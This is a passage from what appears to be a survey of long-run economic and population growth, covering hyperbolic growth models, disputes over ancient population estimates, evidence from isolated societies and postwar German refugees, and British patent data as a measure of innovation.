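Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote in 2001 that singularities don't occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this view, the date of the singularity is roughly when a factor missing from the equation must start to matter.

Roodman discusses several omissions from the model. Innovations take time to spread, but the equation lets each improvement affect the whole economy instantly. Allowing for delays would prevent output from becoming infinite, though it could still become enormous. The model also fixes the share of output that people invest, although they would presumably change their behaviour as growth accelerated. It also ignores the limited supply of energy and natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of natural resources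 that economic activity depletes, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

He concludes that if the long-run pattern continues, another economic explosion will happen, most plausibly through artificial intelligence. He also thinks the human economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, so output might rise sharply, collapse, or do both in turn. He presents the model as an "outside view", a forecast from the overall historical record, to weigh against the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Given the model's errors since 1990, it is much better evidence that acceleration should be taken seriously than it is for any particular date.

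### Re-examinations in 2025

Two groups of physicists reexamined the population curve shortly before the predicted date. Yakovenko plotted the inverse of world population, 1/N, from 10,000 BCE to 2023. When B is 1, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date when population would become infinite.

He found several phases of growth. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew almost exponentially, at about 0.036% a year. Growth then gradually sped up until about 1700. He describes these two phases with one equation, in which the growth rate is a constant plus a term proportional to population. In 10,000 BCE, with 4.5 million people, the second term was only about 1% as large as the first, and the two did not become equal until about 1191. Early growth would therefore look exponential even if a larger population had always raised the growth rate, so data from before 3000 BCE can't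 show whether it did.

Around 1700, growth became much faster. The earlier curve would have led to about 0.8 billion people today and reached infinity in 3130, while the new one reaches infinity in 2030, close to von Foerster's date. The extra growth associated with each additional billion people roughly quadrupled. In Kremer's terms, either each person began to contribute more ideas or each improvement in technology began to support more people. Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels and shows that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. The same pattern would be expected if new inventions drove the rise in both population and carbon dioxide.

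After 2000, the plot of 1/N bends away from the straight line. Yakovenko fits the bend with a formula that replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The formula is symmetrical around the date of the singularity, so it produces an early peak and a steep decline without using data on births. The United Nations' main 2024 projection puts the peak in the mid-2080s. If growth has stayed near 1% a year since 2023, population already passed 8.23 billion in 2025.

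The singularity date is also less certain than a single fitted value suggests, because small changes in the shape of the curve can move it by decades. Yakovenko notes that Johansen and Sornette tried curves with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three fitted the population data up to 2000 reasonably well, with the exponent on the years remaining until the singularity rising from 0.88 for 2030 to 1.14 for 2050.

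In *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (November 2025), Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska analysed growth rates instead of population levels. They found that population grew hyperbolically from about 1680 to 1966, on a curve with a singularity in 2026. Since 1966, in a phase they call "reversed criticality", population has risen roughly in proportion to the number of years since 1919, raised to the power 1.1. This is close to a straight line, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling, from about 2.3% in 1966 to about 1% in 2024 on their curve. They date the break more than thirty years earlier than Yakovenko does, partly because a slowdown appears in the growth rate long before it appears in the level.

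The two analyses disagree about prehistory. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues find that growth was accelerating between 10,000 and 5500 BCE, in the middle of what Yakovenko describes as an exponential phase. They built their series of 206 data points by combining published estimates, discarding apparent gross errors and smoothing the rest. Growth rates calculated from such a series partly reflect the smoothing, which makes the prehistoric phases doubtful. The slowdown since the 1960s is well documented and doesn't depend on these methods. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues also propose the population pattern as a model for the growth of AI, but they don't test it on data about AI systems.

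### What the missed date refutes

For population to become infinite in 2026, more people had to lead to better technology, and better technology had to lead to more people. The second effect stopped when higher incomes became associated with smaller families. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the slowdown in population growth as cancelling the singularity, and suggests that AI could bring the singularity back by turning money into researchers.

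The first link, from people to ideas, could have held throughout. At Kremer's rate of about 0.17% a year per billion people, 8.06 billion people would raise productivity by 1.4% a year, which is unremarkable. This effect does not produce explosive growth unless births rise in response.

A good fit before the break doesn't prove the first link either, because any process in which growth increases with size can produce a hyperbola, including Yakovenko's feedback between population and fossil fuels. The missed date does refute the assumption that the relationship between size and growth stays fixed. Von Foerster's curve matched almost two thousand years of data with an error of about 7%, but within about twenty years population growth fell below the rate the curve required.

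Productivity data test the first link more directly. If ideas never got harder to find, Kremer's slope would imply that productivity growth rose from about 0.5% a year in 1960 to 1.4% in 2023. The predicted rise since 1800 is larger, because world population has grown roughly ninefold since then. But Roodman notes that US output per person has grown fairly steadily since 1820, averaging 1.7% a year. This steady growth suggests that β is above zero, as does Jones's comparison of growth with the number of researchers.

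## Whether pre-industrial growth accelerated smoothly or in steps

Kremer and Roodman fitted curves to thousands of years of data and found that growth sped up as the population or the economy got larger. But a long period of slow growth followed by a single jump around the Industrial Revolution would also produce a fitted curve in which growth rises with size. To tell smooth acceleration from a single jump, researchers need to know whether growth was already speeding up long before 1700, but the population estimates for those centuries are mostly guesses.

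### How compilers estimated ancient populations

For 10,000 BC to 1900, Kremer relied on the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) reconstructed how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their figures. Where a census existed, they worked backwards from it. Elsewhere they considered how many people a given kind of economy could feed, or gave similar countries identical growth rates. Their estimates for Burma begin in 400 BC, but the sources they cite are a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards.

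The compilers also believed that population had grown at a constant percentage rate until the late Middle Ages. They preferred a low world total for AD 1 because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they took to be generally accepted. Fitting a curve to such figures partly recovers the curve they assumed.

The U.S. Census Bureau publishes a table of competing estimates. They range from 1 to 10 million people in 10,000 BC, from 170 to 400 million in AD 1, and from 425 to 540 million in 1500. The figure for AD 1 matters most for the shape of the curve. If it is too low, growth looks too slow before that date and too fast after it. The growth rates below follow from three of the estimates, assuming 4 million people in 10,000 BC:

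| Source | Population in AD 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Annual growth, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| Biraben | 255 million | 0.042% | 0.039% |
| United Nations (1999) | 300 million | 0.043% | 0.034% |

Population growth speeds up by more than half in McEvedy and Jones's figures, barely changes in Biraben's, and slows in the United Nations'. McEvedy and Jones chose a low total to make growth look steady within the first millennium, which also made it look faster than in the millennia before.

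Roodman notes that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, although the gap is clearly larger for AD 1. Authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures, so close agreement isn't independent confirmation. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) calls the method behind all six datasets it considered "educated guess-work".

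For dates before 10,000 BC, Kremer and Roodman used three estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. Deevey multiplied an assumed population density by the area he thought people inhabited. For 300,000 BC, he assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres, which gives 1 million people. Later estimates are not clearly better. Roodman found an arithmetic error in one widely used alternative, which gives a population of half a million even though its own density and area imply 9.65 million.

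Climate researchers built a newer database, HYDE, which gives population at regular intervals for the whole world. Its figures for early periods come from McEvedy and Jones and similar compilations, with interpolated values in between. Roodman left out the interpolated values because they add data points without adding evidence. Interpolation can also make a smooth acceleration look like a series of steps. If a compiler assumes constant growth between estimates, growth appears to change only at the dates of those estimates.

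### World output before 1820

Estimating output for early periods requires income per person as well as population. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, De Long (1998) multiplied Kremer's population series by an estimate of income per person. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, income per person was about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth. De Long applied this relationship to population growth rates back to one million BC, so periods of slow population growth have low income per person in his series by construction.

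Roodman doubts that a relationship from the period when the Malthusian economy was breaking down also describes the period when the economy was still Malthusian. The results of De Long's method also match poorly with later estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison estimated that world income per person fell slightly between AD 1 and 1000 and then rose by a quarter by 1500, while De Long's method gives a large rise followed by a small one. De Long's preferred series also multiplies growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to allow for new and better goods. Goods improved before 1800 too, so correcting only the later period adds to the acceleration.

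AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* used De Long's figures without that last correction. Its results correspond to a value between 0.5 and 0.75 for B, the exponent in the hyperbolic growth equation. When Roodman replaced his own series with De Long's, both ending in 2000, his estimate of B fell only from 0.60 to 0.52. Both series use nearly the same population figures, so this small change is limited evidence that the estimate is robust.

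Kremer argues that random error works against his result, but this holds only if the errors are unrelated to the true population and to one another. Guinnane shows that McEvedy and Jones's errors don't meet this condition, because their rounding rules and their views about each economy affected many figures at once. Such errors could bias the result in either direction. The low total for AD 1 favours Kremer's result, while assuming steady growth within a period would hide any real acceleration during that period.

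### Garfinkel's critique

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argued that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long-standing hyperbolic trend. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

He also repeated Kremer's test without the modern centuries, estimating B for population from data starting in 10,000 BC and adding later observations one at a time. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0, the value for exponential growth. The estimate was significantly below 1 until the data reached about 1750, when it first became significantly greater than 0.

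When Garfinkel then gave longer periods more weight, as Kremer had in some regressions, B was significantly above 0 for most end dates, though still below 1. This result came mostly from one observation, for 10,000 to 5000 BC, which roughly covers the start of farming. Without it, B was again indistinguishable from 0 until about the Industrial Revolution.

The full sample can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps, because Kremer's regression also gives a positive exponent B for an imaginary population that stays constant until 1700 and then grows at 2% a year. His high exponent shows that growth rose at some point, but not that it had been rising all along.

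Garfinkel also looked at radiocarbon evidence. Archaeologists count how many human remains, pieces of charcoal and other deposits in a region date from each period, and use these counts as a rough measure of population. Most of the published graphs he examined show a short, very large surge in these counts, often followed by a plateau or a decline. The archaeologists often attribute the surges to the start of intensive farming. Over the few thousand years around a surge, the average growth rate was about equal to the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500, so growth after AD 1 may not have been unusually fast.

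This evidence is weaker than a new population series would be. Garfinkel relied on published graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own. He also thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data could not help decide the question.

### The replies

Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above 0, not whether it equals 1. His own estimate for output, 0.55, also leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted this point, which weakens his critique because an interval from −0.2 to 0.5 rules out Kremer's simple model but not a slower acceleration.

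Roodman's second objection was that a claim about how well a curve fits needs an explicit model of the errors. Any curve fits any data if the errors can take any values. If someone fits an S-shaped curve that flattens in 1950 and population keeps growing, every later error will be positive. A model that assumes independent errors would count that pattern as evidence against the curve. Kremer had checked his errors for such patterns, but Garfinkel compared curves visually, without such a test. Roodman did accept that growth may have sped up in episodes, since nineteenth-century output was surprisingly high under his own smooth model.

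Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, addressed the question of simplicity in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show acceleration, because an error of a factor of 1.5 in the total for AD 1 would remove it. Biraben's total for that year is 1.5 times McEvedy and Jones's. But he thought discarding these figures leaves the debate where it was before they were considered, and on that basis he favours smooth acceleration.

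The main alternative, three separate periods of exponential growth, needs more adjustable parameters. Extra parameters usually improve a model's fit even when the model is wrong, and they make any particular version less likely to be right before anyone looks at the data. Christiano added that three exponentials fit very badly after 1500, when the data are better, because growth rose over centuries instead of jumping. He thought the radiocarbon surges looked like fluctuations in a noisy but continuous process. The surges also occur at different times in different regions, and a change in how people live may change how many objects they leave behind even if the population stays the same.

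Garfinkel replied that a transition could take several centuries, and that crops from the Americas probably boosted Old World populations after 1500. He also gave more weight to historians' accounts of how differently foraging, farming and industrial societies worked, and considered the two views about equally plausible. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to believe before looking at the data. Christiano's argument from simplicity is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but it can't replace the missing evidence on whether population affected growth before 1500.

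### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson had already worked out a step model in detail. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes history as a few long periods, each with its own constant growth rate. He used De Long's output series but replaced Deevey's population figures with estimates based partly on genetic evidence, starting in two million BC.

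His first version simply adds several exponential curves. Each is negligible at first, and the faster ones eventually dominate the total. His preferred version combines the output of an old mode, x, and a new one, y, as:

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, this is ordinary addition. A higher value makes the switch more abrupt, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

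| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Dominant from | Doubling time, preferred version | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions of Hanson's model had an average error of just under 2%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Part of this advantage comes from flexibility, since a sum of four exponentials has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three. Hanson could not identify the 58-year mode with any real change in the economy, and it seems mainly to smooth the transition to industry.

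In the preferred version, each growth mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next change is similar, the economy will eventually double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's dates for such a change include 2067, 2075 and 2120, depending on which feature of the past repeats. The forecast rests on only three earlier accelerations, and for one of them he compared the growth of animal brains with that of hunter-gatherer output.

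The preferred version also implies that growth is gradually rising towards about 11.6% a year, even without a new mode. World output grew by only about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, which is slower than even the 4.7% of the simple sum's industrial mode. When Hanson fitted both versions to data ending in 1900, the simple sum predicted that output would increase 35-fold over the next century and the preferred version predicted 22-fold, compared with an actual increase of 37-fold.

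Roodman objects that, taken literally, the sum means that the processes behind farming and industry already existed two million years ago and took different lengths of time to become noticeable. In Hanson's interpretation, a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he says that if he is right, hunter-gatherers' productive capacity should have grown fairly smoothly, though he concedes that data for that era are poor.

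Even if growth accelerated in steps in the past, it could still speed up in the future. In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky observes that Hanson's model and the hyperbolic curves both suggest a dramatic acceleration this century. He considers Hanson's extrapolation less straightforward because there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

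Recent evidence for steps comes from productivity data. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts over time, not by equal percentages, and that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again favour constant amounts over constant percentages. These dates support a stepwise account of the last four centuries, but they can't show whether growth accelerated earlier. Researchers studying earlier growth still depend on old compilations. The Our World in Data series on world output since AD 1, updated in July 2026, still lists Maddison's 2010 database among its sources, and Maddison took many of his pre-1500 population figures from McEvedy and Jones.

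### What each reading implies for the returns to research

If growth accelerated smoothly under one stable equation, the population record limits r. In Kremer's Malthusian model with λ = 1, Garfinkel's interval for data up to 1700 implies an r between 0.28 and 0.67 if the land share is one third, and between 0.08 and 0.2 if it is one tenth. The infinite r implied by Kremer's exponent of about 1 therefore depends on treating the modern surge as part of the same smooth curve.

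In a step model, something other than population or accumulated technology may have changed between periods, such as the general productivity of research, θ. Population grew about 0.06% a year after AD 1, when 170 million people were alive on McEvedy and Jones's figures, and 2.02% a year after 1960, when there were 3.02 billion. Growth became 33 times faster while population became 18 times larger. If θ stayed the same, the exponent relating growth to population is about 1.2. If θ rose tenfold, it is about 0.4, and if θ rose 33-fold, it is zero. Without a separate measure of θ, the two growth rates can't distinguish between these exponents, so r could be high or low.

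## Evidence from isolated populations and population shocks

Comparing places at the same date can help separate the effect of population from the effects of everything else that changed over time, if the places differ in population for reasons unrelated to their technology and do not share inventions. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age nearly created these conditions. Forced migration after the Second World War also changed populations abruptly, but the affected regions stayed in close contact.

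### Landmasses separated by rising seas

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer treated this as a natural experiment. If all five regions began with the same technology and population density, the larger ones began with more people, so in his model they should have invented more and, by 1500, supported more people per square kilometre. Ranking the regions by land area rather than population in 1500 avoids a circular argument, because better technology raises population in a Malthusian economy.

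| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

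In 1500, the ranking of regions by technology matched their ranking by land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians did so without the boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools of the mainland. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to area, the four regions still inhabited would fall in this order by chance 1 time in 24, and all five regions 1 time in 120.

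These odds make coincidence unlikely, but they don't show that population was the cause. A larger landmass also tends to have more climates and more wild species to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking. Population density doesn't clearly distinguish Tasmania from Australia. Kremer attributes this to climate, since more than half of Australia is inhospitable desert, while most of Tasmania has a fairly favourable climate.

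For the last column of the table, Kremer calibrated his simple model by choosing the strength of the population effect so that the Old World would reach its actual density in 1500. The calibrated model predicts less than a sixth of the actual density of the Americas. The calibrated effect is also more than six times as strong as the one Kremer estimated from world population growth. He suggests several possible reasons, including differences in land quality and the limited contact across the Sahara. Treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region and starting with 10 million people worldwide raises the predicted density of the Americas to about 0.2, which is still too low. Kremer's population figure for the Americas is also at the low end of published estimates, and a higher one would widen the gap.

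In principle, isolated regions can reveal λ and β separately, which the world population series cannot. If ideas may get harder to find and s is land's share of output, a region's density grows in proportion to:

area^λ · density^(λ − sβ)

The exponent on area is just λ because a larger region has more inventors at the same level of technology. Kremer's densities for the Old World and the Americas fit a λ of 0.4 and a β of zero, which makes r infinite. With s at one third, they fit a λ of 1 and a β of about 3 equally well, which makes r about 0.3. Both combinations predict two to three times Australia's actual density, so Australia can't be used to distinguish between them. The comparison supports a positive effect of population on technology but barely constrains its size.

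### How a small population could lose skills

Tasmanians seem to have lost technology as well as failing to gain it. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, counts only about 24 items in the Tasmanian toolkit when Europeans arrived, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago.

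Henrich explains such losses with a model of imperfect copying. Each learner in a group of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. The typical copy is worse than the original by an amount a, but copies vary with a spread b, so a few learners surpass their teacher. The larger the group, the better its best learner is likely to be. The average change in skill per generation is:

−a + b · (0.577 + ln N)

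Skill improves only if N exceeds a critical number:

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

For a difficult skill with a/b equal to 8, N* is about 1,670. A group of 4,000 learners would gradually improve it, while a group of 1,000 would gradually lose it. For an easier skill with a/b equal to 6, N* is only about 230, so both groups would keep it. Henrich estimates that there were roughly 800 learners in a Tasmanian population of 4,000, after excluding children and older people and assuming that men and women learned different skills.

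In this model, λ falls as the group grows. Above the critical number N*, a 1% increase in group size N makes skills improve 1/ln(N/N*) per cent faster. That is 1.4% when N is twice the critical number, 0.43% when it is ten times as large and 0.14% when it is a thousand times as large. If the model is right, a λ measured on a tiny, isolated society would be far too high for a large one. The model also allows technology to decline, which the idea production function does not.

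Tasmania's harsh climate could instead explain its simple toolkit. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which lies further south and is also cold and windy, but whose people had bows, barbed harpoons, seal nets and sewn clothing. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and were in contact with larger groups to the north, so the comparison can't separate the effect of population size from that of contact.

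Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the evidence from Tasmania and Henrich's model. They argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and grinding the end, which is easier than making the woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes that Tasmanians continued to produce, whereas Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills disappear first. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that bone tools have to be considered together with the other skills that depended on them. For example, some of the lost tools were probably used to make warm clothing. But they left a full answer on Tasmania to a separate paper. The objection weakens what had been the theory's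 best-known example.

Researchers disagree about how people learn in the model. In simulations by Vaesen, skill does not depend on population size if learners copy only their parents or only the most common behaviour. But if people sometimes copy the most skilled person and otherwise copy their parents, Henrich's equation gives slower change and the same critical number. Population size therefore still matters as long as some learning favours skilled people, and Henrich and colleagues cite field studies that found such learning among foragers and in fishing communities.

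Laboratory experiments avoid uncertainty about who learned from whom. Henrich and colleagues report that larger groups developed better skills in tasks such as knot tying and jigsaw puzzles, and that smaller groups were more likely to lose skills. But Fay and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found that paper planes flew farther over successive generations of participants when each person could study one earlier plane, but not when they could study two or four. More examples may have overloaded participants' memory. Access to more people's ideas can therefore help or hinder, depending on the task.

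### Tool kits and the problem of contact

Island societies provide a larger sample than Kremer's five landmasses. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island groups around the time of early European contact, counting both the tools and their working parts. In an example from the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part and a baited bamboo crab trap has 16. Island groups with larger populations had more tools and more complicated ones.

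*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard et al., 2013) found the same pattern in 40 farming and herding groups from around the world. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of tool parts. The risk of food shortage, which gives people a reason to build more specialised tools, did not explain the result.

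Most tests on hunter-gatherers have found no relationship between population size and toolkits. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had compared population size with at least one other explanation. Two, both of food producers, supported a population effect. The other six did not, and four of those found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk.

Henrich and colleagues object that the six studies measured the wrong population. The theory concerns everyone who shares techniques, which can be many more people than an ethnographer counts in one community. One North American dataset treats nine Shoshone groups as separate cases, although they intermarried and held rituals together. Other groups in the sample traded over long distances with shell money. Comparing their toolkits is a little like comparing the tools available in different American cities. The population counts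 are also doubtful. The source behind most of the negative results matches reliable historical figures for only one of the 15 Californian groups that have them, and it gives 360 people for a group that another source puts at 3,900. Several of the six studies also reuse the same or similar data, and one contains no statistical test of the question.

These criticisms make the negative results uninformative rather than supportive. If the relevant population is everyone who shares ideas, a test has to measure contact separately, or supporters can explain away any failure. Oceania is a better setting because the sea limits contact and Kline and Boyd had information about how much contact there was, but their sample was only ten groups.

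The two studies that found a positive correlation between population and toolkits also have problems. Larger societies tend to have more specialists, who can master harder techniques because they practise more, and neither study accounted for this. Better fishing gear can also feed more people, so causation could run from tools to population. A count of tools and parts does not measure productivity, so even a reliable correlation would show only the sign of the effect, not the value of λ or r.

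### Refugees in post-war Germany

Modern migration offers better data and a clearer cause of population change. Between 1945 and 1950, about eight million ethnic Germans expelled from Eastern Europe arrived in West Germany, increasing its population by almost 20%. The occupying armies sent the refugees mostly to places where housing had survived the bombing. Some counties received hardly any, while others almost doubled in population. *Market Size and Spatial Growth* (Peters 2022) uses these differences to study what happened to more than 500 counties.

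The refugees mostly went to rural and poorer counties, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Peters controlled for pre-war population density, income, industry and wartime destruction. In a second approach, he used only the variation in refugee numbers explained by a county's distance from the regions of expulsion.

With the controls, a refugee share 10 percentage points higher had no detectable effect on income per person in 1950. By 1961 it had raised the population by 10% to 12% and income per person by 5% to 7%. That is about 0.5% to 0.6% more income per person for each 1% of extra population. The estimates that use distance are less certain and imply about 0.2% to 0.4%.

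Peters had to use a model to estimate the effect on the whole country, because there was no West Germany without refugees to compare it with. In the model, the refugees first reduced income per person by about 3%, partly because farmland was limited, but had raised it by about 12% after 25 years. The gain grows because existing know-how makes it cheaper to start new firms. Peters also found that this feedback was too weak for a larger population to raise growth permanently, which is consistent with a β above zero.

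Peters's study comes closer to measuring r than the other comparisons in this section, because it relates productivity directly to population. But 1961 is too early to show the full long-run effect, and part of the gain came from workers moving out of farming. The refugees were more likely than locals to work in manufacturing.

The distance-based estimate of the income effect is also no longer statistically significant without Bavaria, which has almost 200 of the counties. Peters (2024) clarified in *Update regarding data source* that his figures for 1935 and 1950 are taxable sales per resident, while those for 1957 to 1974 are output per member of the "economic population", a German measure that adjusts for commuting. The apparent increase in the effect between 1950 and 1961 may therefore partly reflect the change of measure.

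*The Long-Run Effects of Immigration* (Ciccone and Nimczik, 2024) provides a separate test by comparing municipalities close to the former border between the French and American occupation zones in south-west Germany. France severely restricted the entry of refugees to its zone until spring 1948, while the United States admitted them to its own. Population density on the two sides had never differed significantly before 1945, but since 1950 it has been more than 20% higher on the American side. Output per worker there is now 13% higher, hourly wages are 8% higher and rents 12% higher. This amounts to at most about 0.7% more output per worker for each 1% of extra density, similar to Peters's figures.

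Ciccone and Nimczik checked for differences in wartime destruction, education, industry and occupation policy, and found none that explained the gap. The evidence that population has a causal effect on local productivity is therefore fairly convincing. They attribute the effect to the advantages of density, which include better matching of workers to firms, greater use of specialised suppliers and the spread of knowledge. Only some of these advantages involve new ideas.

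Because the regions are in contact, comparing them can also miss the benefits of ideas that spread widely, which are part of what the idea production function describes. If a firm on the American side invents something and firms on the French side copy it, productivity rises on both sides and the gap between them doesn't change. The comparison can include local benefits of density that have nothing to do with invention, too. Ciccone and Nimczik found more patenting on the denser side, which is direct evidence of more invention there. But some of those inventors might otherwise have worked across the old border, so the extra patents don't show how many new ideas the larger population added to Germany as a whole.

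## Patents and early productivity series as measures of new ideas

Patents record inventions more directly than tool kits or local wages do, and they go back much further than modern research statistics. Economists have annual patent counts for Britain from 1620 and the text of US patents from 1840, and they can reconstruct English productivity back to 1250 from wages and population. These records cover the centuries in which sustained growth began, but using them requires assumptions about how patents or wages relate to ideas.

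### How a patent count enters the equation

Some studies treat patents as the output of research. They count each year's patents as new ideas and relate them to research effort, I, and to the stock of earlier ideas, S, which they often measure by adding up past patents:

new patents per year = θ · S^φ · I^λ

This is the older form of the idea production function, with φ = 1 − β.

Other studies treat patents as an input. Nobody counted researchers in the eighteenth century, so these studies use the number of patents as a proxy for I and productivity growth as the output. The choice matters when patenting changes. If the same inventors start to produce half as many patents, ideas will appear to have become harder to find in a study that uses patents as output, while research effort will appear to have halved in one that uses them as input.

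Using patents as output also requires an assumption about how much each one raises productivity. Suppose constant research effort yields 1,000 patents every year. If each patent adds the same amount to productivity, percentage growth slows as productivity rises, and β is 1. If each patent raises productivity by the same percentage, the growth rate stays constant, and β is 0. The patent count is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires separate data on productivity.

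### Law, fees and the decision to patent

Britain's Patents, Designs and Trade Marks Act of 1883 cut the initial fee for a patent from £25 to £4. Applications rose from about 6,000 in 1883 to about 17,000 in 1884, when the new fee took effect. British inventiveness is unlikely to have nearly tripled in a year. The jump looks like a sudden rise in research productivity if patents are used to measure output, or like a near-tripling of research effort with little effect on growth if they are used to measure input. Erdil and colleagues warn that such legal changes lead to estimates of λ that are much too low.

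*Four Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Madsen, Ang and Banerjee, 2010) tested British patent applications from 1620 to 2006 for structural breaks, estimating the break dates from the data. The estimated break in the number of applications was in 1853, just after an Act of 1852 made patenting cheaper and simpler. For applications per worker, the estimated break was in 1884.

Madsen and colleagues nevertheless defend patents as a measure of innovation. They cite a 1989 study by Sullivan that found no shift in the propensity to patent within individual industries. That finding is difficult to reconcile with the jump in 1884. They also cite evidence that 87% of Britain's great inventors between 1750 and 1930 held patents. This shows that important inventors used the patent system, but not that they patented a constant share of their inventions. High fees may have raised the average value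 of patents by discouraging trivial applications, but if so, that average dropped when fees fell.

### Four centuries of British patents

Madsen and colleagues used patent applications as the input to research. They wanted to know why rising research effort had not produced ever faster growth. Semi-endogenous theory attributes this to ideas getting harder to find. Schumpeterian growth theory, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, instead holds that a larger economy makes more kinds of product and so spreads its research more thinly. In the notation used here, their equation is:

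growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (X/Q)^λ

X is the number of patent applications and Q is the variety of products, measured by the labour force. In the Schumpeterian version, β is zero and growth depends on patents per worker. A constant number of patents per worker can then sustain growth forever, even if the population stops growing. In the semi-endogenous version, β is positive and growth does not depend on Q, so steady growth requires a rising number of patents.

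Madsen and colleagues regressed growth in output per worker over five-year periods on patent growth, patents per worker and population growth, which reduces output per worker when land is fixed. Patents per worker were statistically significant in 14 of 18 regressions, and patent growth in none. In the simplest regression for 1620 to 2005, doubling patents per worker raised growth by about one percentage point a year. They conclude that the Schumpeterian theory fits British history, which would mean a β of zero.

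The five-year regressions are a weak test of whether β is positive, because an economy can take many decades to approach the long-run growth rate that semi-endogenous theory predicts. Madsen and colleagues also tested for a long-run relationship between patents and productivity. The results varied widely between periods, and some had the wrong sign. But this test assumes that a patent represented the same amount of effort in 1620 as in 2006.

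In the evidence for the Schumpeterian theory, patents rose faster than they should if research only has to keep up with the variety of products. In that case, 1% growth in the labour force should raise patents by 1%, but they rose by between 2.2% and 3.3%, depending on the period. Cheaper patents could explain some of the excess. So could a positive β, since maintaining growth would then require more research per worker.

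Madsen and colleagues also used their regressions to estimate how much patents and population contributed to changes in growth, measured in percentage points a year:

| Periods compared | Actual change in growth | Contribution of patents per worker | Contribution of population growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1620–1760 and 1761–1850 | −0.38 | +1.57 | −2.51 |
| 1760–1850 and 1851–1915 | +1.09 | +1.80 | +1.50 |
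| 1620–1915 and 1916–2005 | +1.74 | +1.44 | +0.87 |

They consider this a good fit, and the contributions have the right overall sign in each row. But the sizes are often wrong. For the change after 1850, the two contributions add up to 3.3 points, three times the actual increase. The estimates support the view that rapid population growth hid the benefits of early industrial invention, but they don't measure the returns to research precisely.

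### When English productivity began to grow

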